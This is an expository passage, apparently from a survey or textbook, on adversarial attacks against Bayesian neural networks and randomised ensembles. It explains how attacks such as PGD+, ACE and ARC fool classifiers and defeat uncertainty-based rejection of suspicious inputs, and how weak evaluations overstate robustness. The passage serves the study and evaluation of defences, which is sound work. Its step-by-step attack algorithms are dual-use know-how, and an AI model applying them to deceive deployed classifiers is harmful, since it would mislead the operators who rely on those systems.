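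Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, respond to this kind of problem by making the attacker part of the model. They assume that each label comes from an unseen, attacked version $x'$ of the training input, and that $x'$ follows a distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$ of possible attacks. The posterior then becomes

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\ \propto\ p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',w)\big].$$

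Training approximates this "robust posterior" with variational inference, and prediction works as in any other BNN. If the attack distribution consists of a single worst-case attack and the weights have fixed values, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

This is proper Bayesian inference, but for a different model. The training images were not attacked, so the assumption about where the labels come from is false, but it makes the network more robust and is at least consistent. Arce and colleagues prove that an earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018), alternates between two conditional distributions that can't both belong to the same joint distribution, so its sampler has no valid posterior to converge to.

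The experiments tested several attack distributions on MNIST, using 50-step PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2. Every network in the table is a BNN trained with variational inference.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 6% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% |
| One-step attacks with added noise only | 84% | 58% |
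| Mixture of several attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Half clean, half attacks from a trained network | 96% | 60% |

Training against a distribution of attacks clearly helped. In the last row, a second neural network generated the attacks, so the defender didn't have to choose an attack method in advance. The advantage over standard adversarial training is harder to judge, because the 14% baseline was trained on one-step attacks. A baseline trained with PGD, as in Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, would probably have done much better. The comparison also lacks an ordinary network trained on the same attacks, so it can't show whether the random weights added any protection.

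## Can an attacker also control how certain the network appears?

Averaging over a posterior doesn't stop PGD from changing a BNN's label, but the new label may do little harm if the network reports high uncertainty, because the system can then refuse to answer or pass the image to a person. Several researchers therefore proposed using a BNN's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples. This can work against an attacker who stops as soon as the label changes. But an attacker who keeps optimizing after that, or targets the uncertainty directly, can usually make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and can also lower its confidence in a right one.

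### Two kinds of uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$. It is zero when one class has probability 1, and it is 1 bit when two classes have probability 0.5 each. If $K$ draws give class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ with average $\bar p$, the entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac{H(p_1)+\dots+H(p_K)}{K}}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{model uncertainty}} .$$

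Data uncertainty is high when the image is ambiguous, as with a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. Model uncertainty is high when the draws give confident but conflicting predictions. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much the modeller would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true label.

The table shows four invented inputs to a two-class network with two equally likely draws.

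| Input | True class's probability in each draw | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ambiguous image | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar image | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Attack that fools both draws | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Researchers expected adversarial examples to match the third row. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued that an adversarial change must push an image out of the thin region that real images fill, because it alters the pixels but not what the image shows. Outside that region, nothing forces the posterior draws to agree.

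Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that model uncertainty should detect adversarial examples better than total uncertainty, which is also high for genuine but ambiguous images. They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives an unnatural image of two overlaid digits, while averaging the digits' compressed codes in an autoencoder gives a realistic digit that is hard to read. Total uncertainty was high for both kinds of blend, but model uncertainty rose clearly only for the overlaid digits.

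The fourth row shows the weakness of the idea. If an attack makes every draw give the same wrong answer, the network looks as certain as it does on a clear image. Model uncertainty can't exceed total uncertainty, so both are low when the averaged prediction is confident. Smith and Gal point out that attacks tend to produce confident predictions as a side effect of lowering the true class's probability.

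### Rejection by threshold

A detector of this kind computes the uncertainty of each input and answers only if that uncertainty is at or below a threshold $\tau$. A lower threshold rejects more attacked images but also more clean ones.

Feng and colleagues test many thresholds instead of choosing one. They reject the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99% of the inputs, measure accuracy on the rest each time, and average the results. Half the test images are clean and half are attacked. If the network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a detector that rejects at random scores 50%.

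A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first. After it has rejected a share $r$ of the inputs, accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$, which reaches 100% at $r=0.5$, and the average is about 85%. A detector that rejects all the clean images first scores about 15%. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right if accuracy changed along a straight line.)

### The first detectors

Feinman and colleagues ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured how much the class probabilities varied. With $p_t$ as the vector of probabilities in run $t$, their measure is

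$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2-\Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big\|^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. Smith and Gal later showed that this variance roughly approximates model uncertainty.

The table gives the share of images whose uncertainty rose under attack. Both iterated attacks in it are basic versions of PGD.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
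| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterated, stops at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterated, continues well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The third row already shows the main objection to using uncertainty to detect attacks. When the attack on CIFAR-10 continued past the decision boundary, uncertainty did not rise for 96% of the images. The complete detector still recognised these images because it also measured how closely an image's internal activations resembled those of training images with the same label. Over all attacks, its AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one, was 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Because the detector combined both measures, these results are little evidence of how well uncertainty works alone.

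Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four kinds of BNN on MNIST, including Bayes by Backprop and Monte Carlo dropout. They used FGSM to increase the loss of the averaged prediction. Accuracy fell quickly, but total uncertainty, model uncertainty and the share of draws that disagreed with the majority all rose, much as they did under random noise. They concluded that BNNs could be considered for detecting adversarial examples. But they tested only a one-step attack, which often leaves an image near the decision boundary, and the attack did not try to keep uncertainty low.

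Smith and Gal moved to a harder task, telling photographs of cats from dogs, with a large network that used dropout in its last layer. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. These are the AUCs for a limit of 5 on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack | Total uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Iterated | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterated with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

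They took this as evidence for model uncertainty. But a total-uncertainty AUC of 0.07 is also informative, because a detector that flagged unusually *certain* images would score 0.93 on the same data. An attacker could defeat that detector by stopping the attack once the network's confidence reached an ordinary level.

The figures for model uncertainty are unreliable. Feng and colleagues found several coding errors. One clipped the noisy images so severely that they looked alike and had very low model uncertainty, which made the attacked images stand out. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than random, and model uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Smith and Gal had warned that dropout was not a convincing defence on its own. When they mapped its uncertainty on MNIST, they found regions where the network confidently labelled meaningless shapes.

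### Breaking the dropout detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors, including the dropout part of Feinman and colleagues' detector. Carlini and Wagner's version of that part used 30 runs per image. It caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it.

Their first informed attack treated "detected" as an extra class that the image had to avoid. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The uncertainty $U$ is computed from probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight balanced it against the rest of the objective.

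The second attack left $U$ out altogether. Carlini and Wagner sampled $K$ dropout networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$ and looked for a small change that made all of them choose the same wrong label $t$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_j(x')_i-Z_j(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

together with the size of the change. If every sampled network chooses $t$, new ones probably will too, and the variance is then small. The floor at $-\kappa$ matters because a network stops contributing to the gradient once the wrong label leads by $\kappa$. The attack can then concentrate on the draws that still resist, which an attack on the average cross-entropy loss fails to do.

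This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes. Their average Euclidean length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, large enough that people may begin to notice, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten that they hadn't completely broken. They explain that a change that fools every dropout pattern has to be nearly as strong as one that transfers to a separately trained network. On MNIST, their examples transferred to such a network 90% of the time.

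### PGD+

PGD+, by Feng and colleagues, is designed to defeat both the classifier and the rejection threshold:

1. Take the label that the BNN predicts for the original image and run 40 steps of PGD to make the network abandon it.
2. Starting from the result, run 40 more steps that lower the total uncertainty.
3. In both stages, keep the image within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

Each step averages the predictions of ten posterior draws. The order of the stages matters because lowering entropy favours whichever class is already most likely. In a two-class network, if the true class has probability 0.7, lowering entropy makes the network more certain of the correct answer. If the first stage has already reduced that probability to 0.3, lowering entropy pushes it towards zero. In trials, PGD+ was a stronger attack than 80 steps targeting accuracy alone or a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

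PGD+ uses the network's predicted label, so it doesn't need the true one. But if the network misclassifies the original image, the attack pushes the prediction away from a wrong label and may make it correct. If plain PGD also used predicted labels, this could explain why BNNs kept about 5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, since they misclassified a similar share of clean images.

The table shows the average selective accuracy on the mixture of clean and attacked images, with the same perturbation limits as the accuracy tests.

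| Dataset and attack | HMC | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field | Function-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 63.2% | 24.6% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| MNIST, PGD+ | 60.2% | 27.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD | 47.7% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 30.9% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD+ | 41.3% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | – | 22.9% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD+ | – | 19.7% | 19.9% | 20.1% |

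On CIFAR-10, every detector scored about 20%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the networks mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. Plain PGD alone nearly produced this result, although it doesn't target uncertainty. The second stage helped most against the two variational networks on MNIST, but it slightly weakened the attack on the dropout network on that dataset.

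HMC is the exception, as its detector still scored 60% on MNIST under PGD+, which is better than random. The paper's statement that all methods fail is therefore too strong here. The detector may have scored higher because HMC draws differ more from each other, so it is harder to find a change that leads them all to the same confident prediction. But the HMC network was small, its sampling run was short, and its detector scored only 41% on FashionMNIST. The attack also used only ten draws per step, so a stronger attack might lower both scores.

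### Inputs from a foreign dataset

BNNs more commonly use uncertainty to recognise inputs that belong to none of their classes. For example, a network trained on digits should have high uncertainty on a picture of a shoe. Feng and colleagues mixed test images with an equal number of images from another dataset: FashionMNIST for the MNIST networks, MNIST for the FashionMNIST networks, and photographs of house numbers for CIFAR-10. They then used PGD to lower the uncertainty of the images from the other dataset and left the test images unchanged.

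| Dataset and attack | HMC | Monte Carlo dropout | Mean-field | Function-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 83.9% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| MNIST, PGD | 47.2% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST, no attack | 77.6% | 77.1% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD | 45.1% | 21.4% | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | – | 77.5% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | – | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.2% |

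Without an attack, the MNIST networks came close to the maximum of about 85%. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 networks fell to the minimum of about 15%, so they rejected nearly every genuine image before any foreign one. HMC again did best but was still slightly worse than random. FGSM was much weaker and left the CIFAR-10 networks between 73% and 78%. This is another reason not to judge a detector by one-step attacks.

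### Steering an expectation

PGD+ is a practical method for classifiers. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* treats the problem more generally and also covers regression, in which the model predicts a number. Arce and colleagues give two algorithms for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

The first attack moves an expected value towards a target. Let $g(x,y)$ be any quantity that depends on the input and the outcome, and let $\mu(x')=\mathbb{E}[g(x',y)]$ be its average under the posterior predictive distribution. The attacker chooses a target $G^*$ and minimises $\|\mu(x')-G^*\|^2$ within the limit. To make a ten-class network as unsure as possible, the attacker sets $g$ to a vector with a 1 for the class that occurs and zeros elsewhere, so $\mu$ is the posterior predictive mean, and chooses a target that gives each class a probability of 0.1.

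For a single quantity, the gradient is

$$2\,\big(\mu(x')-G^*\big)\,\nabla\mu(x') ,$$

a product of two expectations. The attacker has to estimate each factor from a separate set of samples, because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages when the factors share their random errors.

For example, suppose a model predicts $wx$, where $w$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the attacker wants an average prediction of 2. At $x=1$ the average is 2, so the gradient should be zero. If the attacker uses the same draw of $w$ in both factors of the gradient, the estimate is $2(w-2)w$, which is $-2$ for $w=1$ and $6$ for $w=3$, or 2 on average. The attack therefore moves away from $x=1$ and settles around $x=0.8$, where the average prediction is 1.6. With separate draws for the two factors, the estimate at $x=1$ averages $2\times 0\times 2=0$.

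The second factor needs care too, because the distribution of the outcome $y$ depends on the input. Its formula therefore has the extra term that plain EOT leaves out:

$$\nabla\mu(x')=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'}\,g(x',y)+g(x',y)\,\nabla_{x'}\log p(y\mid x',w)\big].$$

At each step, the attack draws $N$ samples to estimate the first factor and $M$ new samples to estimate the second. It then multiplies the two estimates, moves the input and projects it back into the permitted region.

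### Reshaping the whole distribution

The second algorithm lets the attacker specify a complete predictive distribution $\pi_A(y)$, for example one with the same mean as before but four times the variance. It minimises the KL divergence from $\pi_A$ to the model's actual prediction, whose gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_A}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_w[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y\mid x',w)]}{\mathbb{E}_w[p(y\mid x',w)]}\right].$$

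If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one wrong class, this attack is the same as the attack on the loss of the average, aimed at that class. It has the same sampling bias, which here comes from the ratio, and using separate samples doesn't remove that bias.

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo. They write the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, one for each doubling of the number of samples. In the earlier table on sampling bias, the first draw's gradient size averaged 0.050 with one sample and 0.074 with two, and approached 0.098 as the number of samples grew. The rough estimate is therefore 0.050, the first correction is 0.024, and all later corrections add up to another 0.024.

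The algorithm doesn't compute the whole series:

1. Draw an outcome $y$ from $\pi_A$.
2. Choose a level $\ell=0,1,2,\dots$ at random, with a probability $\omega_\ell$ proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$.
3. Take $M_0 2^\ell$ posterior samples and compute the ratio.
4. If $\ell>0$, split the samples into halves, compute the ratio for each half and subtract the average of the two.
5. Divide the result by $\omega_\ell$, which makes up for how rarely the algorithm picks that level.
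6. Average over $R$ such choices, then move and project the input.

If $\tau$ is greater than 1, the expected number of posterior samples per step is finite:

$$R\,M_0\,\frac{1-2^{-\tau}}{1-2^{-(\tau-1)}} .$$

With $\tau=1.5$, that is about $2.2\,R M_0$. The algorithm stops at level 0 about 65% of the time and rarely needs a large sample.

It is unclear whether the correction makes the attack stronger. Dividing by small probabilities makes the gradient noisier, and in the attacks on smoothed classifiers an unbiased estimator did much worse than a biased one. The experiments compare both algorithms against a one-step attack, but not against an iterated attack that uses the plain, slightly biased ratio.

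### Results on regression

In Bayesian linear regression with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance is

$$\sigma^2+x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x ,$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. The attacker can only affect the second term, which is the model uncertainty. With two independent features of variance 1, a noise variance of 1 and 700 training examples, an input would have to be about 46 units from the centre of the data to have four times the noise variance. With ten examples, about 6 units would be enough.

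The experiments are consistent with this. Arce and colleagues expected attacks on uncertainty to fail with plentiful data, so they used only ten observations. Even then, they couldn't reach the target variance from a point within the training data. With 1,000 observations, they could raise the variance if the two features had a correlation of about 0.98, because the data then provide little information about inputs that don't follow that correlation.

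They also tested linear models on three real datasets. The first algorithm's target was an average prediction of twice the typical value of the response. The second algorithm's target was double the mean and four times the variance of each prediction. The table gives the remaining distance from the target for three limits on the Euclidean length of the change.

| Dataset | Mean: no attack | Mean: 0.2 | Mean: 0.5 | KL: no attack | KL: 0.2 | KL: 0.5 |
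|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Energy efficiency | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.5 | 24.4 | 15.8 |
| California housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The housing model was very easy to steer, and the energy model was harder to steer. In another test, a BNN with three hidden units predicted wine quality from a producer's measurements. A change of length 0.7 to these measurements raised the predicted probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9 and widened the distribution.

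These changes aren't necessarily small. The wine features appear to run from 0 to 1, and an attack of length 0.3 raised one of them from 0.087 to 0.313. Whether anyone would notice depends on what the feature measures and who checks it.

### Raising and lowering uncertainty on MNIST

An attacker has more ways to change the uncertainty of a classifier than that of a linear regression, because a classifier's data uncertainty also depends on the input. Arce and colleagues used variational inference to train a BNN with two hidden layers of ten units on MNIST. They tried to raise its entropy on digits and lower it on notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J.

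Changes of Euclidean length 0.5 were very effective at making the network unsure about digits. Lowering its uncertainty about letters was harder, but changes of the same length still nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and unmodified digits. When the system kept only its most certain predictions from a mixture of both datasets, accuracy fell sharply at every threshold. The two algorithms did about equally well on letters, and the second did better on digits.

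Raising uncertainty is probably easier than lowering it, because the attacker only has to move an image towards a decision boundary. There, each draw may split its probability between classes, or different draws may favour different classes, and either is enough to raise the uncertainty. To lower it, the attacker has to get nearly all the draws to agree confidently on the same class.

A change of length 0.5 is very small for an MNIST image. Feng and colleagues' limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a length of up to 8.4. However, the network was tiny, so larger BNNs may need larger changes.

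### Attacks that leave the labels alone

An attacker can also ruin the uncertainty without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, do this with an attack called ACE:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted label.
2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
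3. If the label changes, halve $\varepsilon$ and try again, up to 15 times.

Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy sees nothing unusual. But the network is more confident when it is wrong. The changes to the inputs can be very small because they don't have to move an input across a decision boundary.

Galil and El-Yaniv kept only a network's most confident predictions, measured their error rate, and averaged it over every possible share of predictions kept. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this average was 7.0%. With full knowledge of the network and changes of at most 0.005 per pixel, ACE raised it to 55.5%. The network misclassified 24% of all images, so ranking its predictions at random would give an average of about 24%, and the worst possible ranking would give about 58%.

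The attacks in the next table used ResNet-50 surrogates instead of the target's gradients. For the dropout networks, predictions were ranked by their total uncertainty over 30 runs.

| Target | No attack | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout off | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout on | 9.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% |
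| VGG16, dropout off | 8.1% | 9.4% | 20.8% |
| VGG16, dropout on | 8.6% | 9.5% | 18.9% |

Dropout gave only slight protection, and using 30 runs instead of 10 made almost no difference. The ensemble resisted better than a single ResNet-50 but still lost most of the value of its ranking. An attacker who knew the dropout network did more damage by attacking a copy with dropout switched off than by attacking the entropy over several random runs, except at very small perturbation limits.

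ACE's main limitation is that it needs the true label of every image to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. PGD+ and the attacks by Arce and colleagues don't need true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could use another accurate model to guess the labels, or could ignore them. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans could raise the confidence of the lender's model whenever it approves an application and lower it whenever it refuses one.

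## How are networks attacked that pick one of several models at random?

A randomised ensemble keeps a small set of trained networks $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and answers each query with just one of them, choosing $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. An ordinary ensemble runs every member and averages their scores, so the randomised version needs only a fraction of the computation. The attacker knows the networks and their probabilities but not which network will answer, and looks for the change with the highest expected error rate:

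$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\ne y\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if network $i$ gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise. With so few networks, the attacker can compute averages exactly instead of sampling. This ought to make such ensembles easy to evaluate, but averaged gradients overstated their robustness by up to 28 percentage points.

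### Boosted adversarial training

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proposes a two-network defence called boosted adversarial training (BAT). The main network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second is then trained on adversarial examples computed against the main one. The second network therefore resists those examples but not attacks on itself.

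When the main network answered 80% of queries, they reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. They attacked using 100-step PGD on the exact average loss.

These figures already suggested that the attack on both networks was too weak. Attacking only the main network leaves it right on 42% of images. Even if the second network then makes no mistakes, the ensemble is right only $0.8\times 42\%+20\%=53.6\%$ of the time. The attack on both networks should have lowered accuracy at least that far, but it left the ensemble right 55% of the time.

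### Why averaged gradients can miss

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain the problem using linear two-class networks. If $w_i$ is the gradient of network $i$'s margin and $p_i$ is its probability for the true class, the gradient of the average cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,(1-p_i)\,w_i .$$

The gradient averaged over the members has the same direction as the gradient for a single linear classifier that blends their weights. Each PGD step therefore attacks this blended classifier, which may not be one of the networks that answer queries.

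Their illustration has two equally likely networks. To put numbers on it, let the margins be $0.8-\delta_1$ and $0.8-\delta_2$, and let the attacker make a change of Euclidean length up to 1:

| Change | Margin of network 1 | Margin of network 2 | Average loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.58 | 50% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0% |

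Each of the first two changes fools one of the two networks, so it succeeds on half the queries. The averaged gradient points along the diagonal and leads to the third change, which fools neither network. More steps or random restarts wouldn't help, because the average loss is highest there. Lowering both networks' confidence raises the average loss, but the error rate rises only when the input crosses a network's decision boundary.

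Dbouk and Shanbhag's formal proof uses two networks with exactly opposite weights. Their gradients cancel at the original image, so the attack never moves, although a step in either direction would fool one of them. This is less of a concern in practice because a random start makes one network slightly less confident than the other. The less confident network's gradient then gets more weight, and the attack continues until it fools that network.

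### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), goes through the networks one by one and checks the error rate directly. It repeats the following procedure for a fixed number of steps, each of length up to $\eta$:

1. Start with an empty step $u=0$ and take the most probable network first.
2. Treat that network as linear around the current image. For each rival class, divide the current label's lead by the size of the lead's gradient, which gives the distance to the decision boundary. Pick the nearest boundary, at distance $\zeta$.
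3. Let $g$ be the direction of the shortest path to that boundary, with length 1. If the boundary is within reach ($\zeta<\eta$) and an earlier network has already had its turn, give $g$ the weight
$$\beta=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\zeta}\left|\frac{w\cdot u}{\|w\|_q}+\zeta\right|+\rho ,$$
where $w$ is the gradient of the lead, $\rho$ is a small constant, and the norm $\|w\|_q$ is $\ell_1$ for an $\ell_\infty$ limit and $\ell_2$ for an $\ell_2$ limit. For a linear network, this weight is large enough to cross the boundary wherever $u$ was pointing.
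4. Rescale $u+\beta g$ to length $\eta$ and pull the resulting image back into the permitted region.
5. Keep the new step unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy, then move on to the next most probable network.
6. After the last network, add the step to the overall change, again unless that raises the expected accuracy.

In the example, with one step of length 1, ARC first moves to $(1, 0)$ and fools network 1. It then turns towards the boundary of network 2, with $\beta\approx 4$, and ends at about $(0.24,\ 0.97)$, which fools network 2 instead. No attack of this length can achieve an error rate above 50%, because fooling both networks takes a change longer than 1.13.

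For linear two-class networks that all classify the original input correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC fools at least one of them whenever a permitted change can. But ARC doesn't always find the best change. If the limit in the example rises to 1.2, an attack that follows averaged gradients reaches $(0.85,\ 0.85)$ and fools both networks, while ARC with one full-length step still fools only one. Smaller, repeated steps solve this case, but an evaluator should still run both attacks.

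ARC needs a gradient for every rival class, which is slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, checking only the four highest-scoring rivals cut the time to attack the whole test set from 50 minutes to under four minutes and raised the measured robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

### What ARC found

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT ensembles and chose the probabilities that looked best under the averaged-gradient attack. The main network received about 90% of the queries. The table gives robust accuracies for ResNet-20 networks, or ResNet-18 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers. The $\ell_2$ limit was 128/255, and the $\ell_\infty$ limit was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

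| Dataset and norm | Main network alone, ARC | Ensemble, averaged gradients | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 65.5% | 74.7% | 60.2% |
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 61.1% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 31.9% | 41.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
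| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 46.0% | 49.6% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Under ARC, adding the second network to the main one weakened the defense in seven of the eight rows.

In the remaining row, SVHN with an $\ell_\infty$ limit, ARC seems to have missed some attacks. The second network could be fooled on every image, and the main network on 51% of them. ARC left an accuracy of 52%, but an attacker who used the main network's adversarial example wherever one existed, and the second network's otherwise, would leave $0.9\times 49\%+0.1\times 51\%\approx 49\%$.

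Random starts and restarts didn't strengthen the attack that uses averaged gradients. On CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the ensemble's accuracy under attack rose from 61.1% to 62.8% when the attack began at a random point, and to 63.0% with ten restarts. Restarting selects the attempt with the highest average loss, which may not have the highest error rate. When the main network answered at least 80% of queries, attacking it alone worked better than any of the averaged attacks.

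Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes attacks transfer poorly between members of an ensemble. Each network was right about 87% of the time on adversarial examples computed for the others, but had no resistance to examples computed for itself. When one of the three was picked uniformly at random, robust accuracy was 43.4% under averaged gradients and 14.9% under ARC. A change designed for all the members can therefore often fool them even when attacks on one member rarely transfer to another.

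### Averaging the probabilities instead

In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag credit *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) with another attack that independently broke BAT. It computes the loss from the average of the networks' softmax probabilities instead of averaging their individual losses.

The difference matters for BAT because its second network is so easy to fool. The average loss keeps rising as an already fooled network becomes more wrong, as it does with the draws of a BNN, so much of the original attack probably went into needlessly raising the second network's loss.

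For confident networks, the averaged probability is close to the ensemble's expected accuracy, because each network gives the true class a probability near 1 when it is right and near 0 when it is wrong. For less confident networks, an attack can still lower the averaged probability without lowering the expected accuracy. In the two-network example, the averaged probability is 0.57 at $(1, 0)$ and 0.52 on the diagonal, so this attack also produces the diagonal change, which fools neither network.

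The choice of average matters less when all members are robust. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks, each equally likely to be picked, under perturbations with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at most 8/255. In the last column, ARC goes through the networks in random order so that it doesn't favour any of them.

| How the networks were trained | Average loss | Averaged probabilities | ARC | ARC, random order |
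|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, on attacks | 54.5% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 51.4% |
| MRBoost | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BARRE | 54.5% | 54.1% | 53.6% | 52.1% |

MRBoost, the training method from *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, is intended for ensembles that average their networks' outputs. BARRE is Dbouk and Shanbhag's method for randomised ensembles. It trains the networks one after another, each on attacks against the ensemble built so far, including the network being trained.

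### When choosing at random can help

Pinot and colleagues based BAT on a game between a defender, who chooses a classifier, and an attacker, who is penalized for altering inputs. For any fixed classifier, some other classifier does better against the best attack on the first. They prove that the defender can always lower the attacker's payoff by sometimes using a second classifier, the one that does best against the attack on the first.

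In one toy example, an attacker can fool a fixed classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but exposes four new ones, leaving seven. If the defender instead uses a second classifier half the time, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time. On average, $2+3+1.5=6.5$ attacks succeed.

Their theorem depends on the penalty for altering an input. With a penalty of $\lambda$, an attacker gains $1-\lambda$ from an attack that always works but only $0.5-\lambda$ on average from one that works half the time. Researchers normally measure robust accuracy without this penalty.

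Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper gives exact conditions without a penalty. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the error rates of two networks when the attacker targets each separately, and let $P$ be the share of inputs on which either network can be fooled but no single change fools both. Choosing at random beats the better network if and only if

$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2| .$$

It is then best to pick each network with probability one half, which gives an error rate of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)/2$. If both networks have an error rate of 50% and $P$ is 20%, the ensemble's error rate is 40%. If the second network's error rate is 80% instead, $P$ must exceed 30% for random choice to beat using the first network alone. A split of 90 to 10 can never be the single best choice, which is another reason to distrust the evaluation that favoured it for BAT.

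For $M$ networks sorted from the lowest error rate to the highest, the ensemble's error rate $\eta$ satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}\ \le\ \eta\ \le\ \eta_M .$$

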